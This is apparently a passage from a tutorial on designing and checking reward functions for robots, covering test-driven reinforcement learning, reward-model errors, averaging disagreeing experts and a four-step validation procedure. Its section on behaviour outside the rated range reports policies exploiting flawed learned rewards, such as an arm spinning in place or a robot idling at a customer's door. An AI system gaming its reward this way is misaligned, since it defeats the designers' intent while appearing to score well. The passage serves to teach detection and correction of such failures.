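The engineer can also state what counts as good enough instead of setting weights. Yu, Wu and Ke use two kinds of test in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*. A pass/fail test sets a requirement, such as "the torso is at least 1.2 metres high". An indicative test measures a quantity, such as the height itself, to guide training towards the requirement. The aim is a policy whose runs pass every pass/fail test.

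Software compares two runs as follows:

1. If both pass every test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the run that passes more tests wins.
3. If they pass equally many, the software goes through the tests from hardest to easiest, judged by past pass rates. The first test that only one run passes decides.
4. If the runs are still level, the software compares the measured quantities in the same way, starting with the one that training has improved least.

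One network uses the Bradley–Terry model to learn a total reward for each run from these comparisons, and a second network divides that total among the steps. The researchers prove that if the total never falls as runs get closer to passing every test, a certain type of training brings the policy closer to passing every test. The four rules are only a heuristic for judging which run is closer.

Their clearest example is a simulated two-legged robot that has to run with its torso upright and high enough. The benchmark's own reward is

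Reward = (3 × height + upright) / 4 × (5 × speed + 1) / 6

Each quantity in this reward is itself a score, and height has three times the weight of uprightness. Even so, the robot trained with this reward kept its torso upright but too low. The robot trained with tests met both requirements and ran just as fast, although its movements were less steady. On other tasks, the method matched or beat the benchmark's reward with one training algorithm, but with PPO it fell well behind on some of them.

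The tests still contain trade-offs. Suppose the delivery robot has four: arrive within fifteen minutes, jolt at most once, keep the parcel dry and touch no pedestrian. A run that hits a pedestrian but passes the other three ranks above one that is late and jolting but touches nobody, because every test counts equally. The engineer could split the pedestrian test into several, but the number of tests would then act as a weight. Setting the thresholds also requires an expert's judgement. No human raters took part in the experiments. Pass/fail tests suit requirements that the robot can meet all at once, because when it can't, the order of the comparisons determines which ones it gives up.

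### Behaviour outside the rated range

A reward model learns from the runs the expert has rated, but training searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward. This search favours behaviour that the model overrates. If 100 policies are equally good and the model's error for each has a standard deviation of 1 point, the policy with the highest prediction is overrated by 2.5 points on average.

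Tien and colleagues show that good predictions on unseen runs don't protect against this. They trained reward models on 52,326 pairwise choices made by a program, with all the necessary information in the input:

| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

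The learned rewards scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones, so the training algorithm had optimised the rewards correctly. In the feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached from the front. Suppose the software records a spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth as 10 and one 10 centimetres behind it as −10. In front of the mouth, a lower number means a closer spoon. The learned reward favoured lower numbers even below zero, so the arm kept moving the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

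In the reaching task, good runs happened to be slightly faster, and the learned reward gave a small bonus for speed. The bonus hardly mattered at the speeds in the rated runs. But the trained arm folded up and spun on the spot far faster than it had moved in any rated run, so the bonus outweighed the rest of the reward.

Rewarding a step towards the goal can have a similar effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a reward one-twentieth the size of the main one, given at an intermediate stage, keeps the agent there forever. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a delivery that takes forty minutes including the return trip, an average of 0.25 points per minute. Every good run includes some time at the customer's door, so the model might give half a point for each minute there. The robot would then earn twice as much per minute by standing at the door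 as by making deliveries.

Tien and colleagues tried penalising policies for leaving the range of the rated runs, but this made performance even worse because it gave the policy another quantity to exploit. It is more reliable to keep collecting ratings while the robot trains. If the expert sees the robot standing at the door and gives it a low rating, the next version of the reward model can correct the mistake.

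In experiments by Kharyal and colleagues, a program rated R4's runs during training. The training software requested ratings often at first and less often later. It drew on the 50 most recent runs, some with high predicted rewards and some with lower ones, and half the time it picked the segment with the highest prediction. Checking such segments is sensible because overrated behaviour has high predictions by definition. On two of three tasks, R4 did about as well without this schedule and selection method, so these details seem to matter less than having recent runs in the data.

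The expert also needs to see bad runs. *Asking Smarter Questions* warns that reward models fitted only to acceptable behaviour give too much reward to behaviour that people reject. The engineer can produce these runs without training anything by scripting a robot to park at the door or drive in circles, and can then check the reward it earns, much as the researchers did with the hopping robot.

### Experts who disagree

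Averaging two experts' weights can produce a robot that neither of them would choose. The sandwich shop thinks a jolt is as bad as two extra minutes, while the laboratory thinks it is as bad as sixteen. If a minute costs both of them half a point, their weights on jolts are 1 and 8. The average is 4.5, which makes a jolt worth nine minutes. The table gives the total cost of each route in minutes, with jolts converted at each exchange rate:

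| Route | Minutes | Jolts | Shop | Laboratory | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 2 | **14** | 42 | 28 |
| Middle | 14 | 1 | 16 | 30 | **23** |
| Smooth | 24 | 0 | 24 | **24** | 24 |

The shop wants the short route and the laboratory wants the smooth one. With the average of their weights, the robot takes the middle one. That may be a fair compromise if one robot has to treat both customers alike. Averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two rewards, so the robot never takes a route that both experts consider worse than another.

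However, the result depends on how the engineer averages. If the laboratory's expert spreads her ratings twice as widely, her weights double to 1 and 16. A jolt is then worth about eleven minutes on average, and the smooth route scores highest. The engineer could prevent this by rescaling each expert's weights so that a minute has the same weight for both, as in the table. But he could equally well give a jolt the same weight for both, which would make it worth 3.6 minutes, and the short route would score highest. The same two opinions can therefore justify any of the three routes. The geometric mean of the exchange rates, 5.7 minutes, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the scale or on which objective serves as the unit. Using it is still a choice about how much each expert's preference counts, and if the robot is told who ordered the parcel, separate weights are better.

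The studies with human raters mostly measure disagreement about ratings. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters gave the same completion rating to only 42% of the clips they shared, and the same naturalness rating to 53%, though they put the clips in much the same order for completion. When one rater saw a clip again without warning, the two naturalness ratings matched 62% of the time and had a correlation of 0.71. Some of the disagreement between the raters may therefore be ordinary inconsistency, although there were only 16 repeats. Kharyal and colleagues' participants also differed in how many categories they used.

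None of these figures shows whether the raters would trade one objective for another at the same rate, so the engineer fits separate weights for each expert and compares the exchange rates. If the shop's rate is 2 minutes with a standard error of 1 and the laboratory's is 16 minutes with a standard error of 3, the difference is 14 minutes with a standard error of about 3.2, which is far too large to be noise. If the rates were 3 and 5 minutes with the same standard errors, pooling the ratings would be reasonable.

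### A checking procedure

An engineer can combine these tests into four steps. Suppose the delivery robot's expert has time for about 100 ratings.

1. **Repeated items.** The engineer shows her ten runs a second time, mixed in with the others. The typical difference between her two ratings, divided by √2, gives the noise in a single rating. If it is nearly as large as the differences between good and bad runs, she needs clearer recordings or a simpler task before any fit is worth checking.

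2. **Held-out ratings.** The engineer fits the weights without the ratings from two or three buildings, then predicts those ratings. Leaving out whole buildings is a stricter test than leaving out random runs, because random runs share the accidental patterns of the rest. The part of the error that noise doesn't explain is about √(error² − noise²). With a noise of 1 point, a typical error of 1.2 leaves 0.7 points unexplained, which is probably tolerable. An error of 2.5 leaves 2.3 points, and the engineer should look for a missing feature, a threshold or an interaction.

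3. **Perturbed weights.** The four ratings in the least-squares example made a jolt worth four minutes, give or take 2.2. The engineer plans routes with jolts worth 1.8 minutes and then 6.2. If avoiding a kerb takes one extra minute, the robot takes the smooth route both times, and if it takes twelve, it goes over the kerb both times. With a five-minute detour, its choice changes, so that is the comparison to show the expert. If the policy needs training, he has to train it once at each end of the range.

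4. **Inspection of the trained policy.** The expert rates about 20 new runs by the trained robot, including those with the highest predicted rewards. The engineer mixes in some old runs, hides the predictions and displays any measurements that the camera misses. He also asks her to describe anything she disliked, since a low number can't name a missing feature. If the model predicts 9.5 for runs that she rates 6, training has found an error in the reward. He adds the new ratings, refits the weights, retrains the robot and repeats the inspection.

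Even if the expert finds nothing wrong in twenty runs, the robot could still misbehave on up to 14% of its deliveries (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 faultless runs. For faults as serious as hitting a pedestrian, the engineer needs sensors that check every run.
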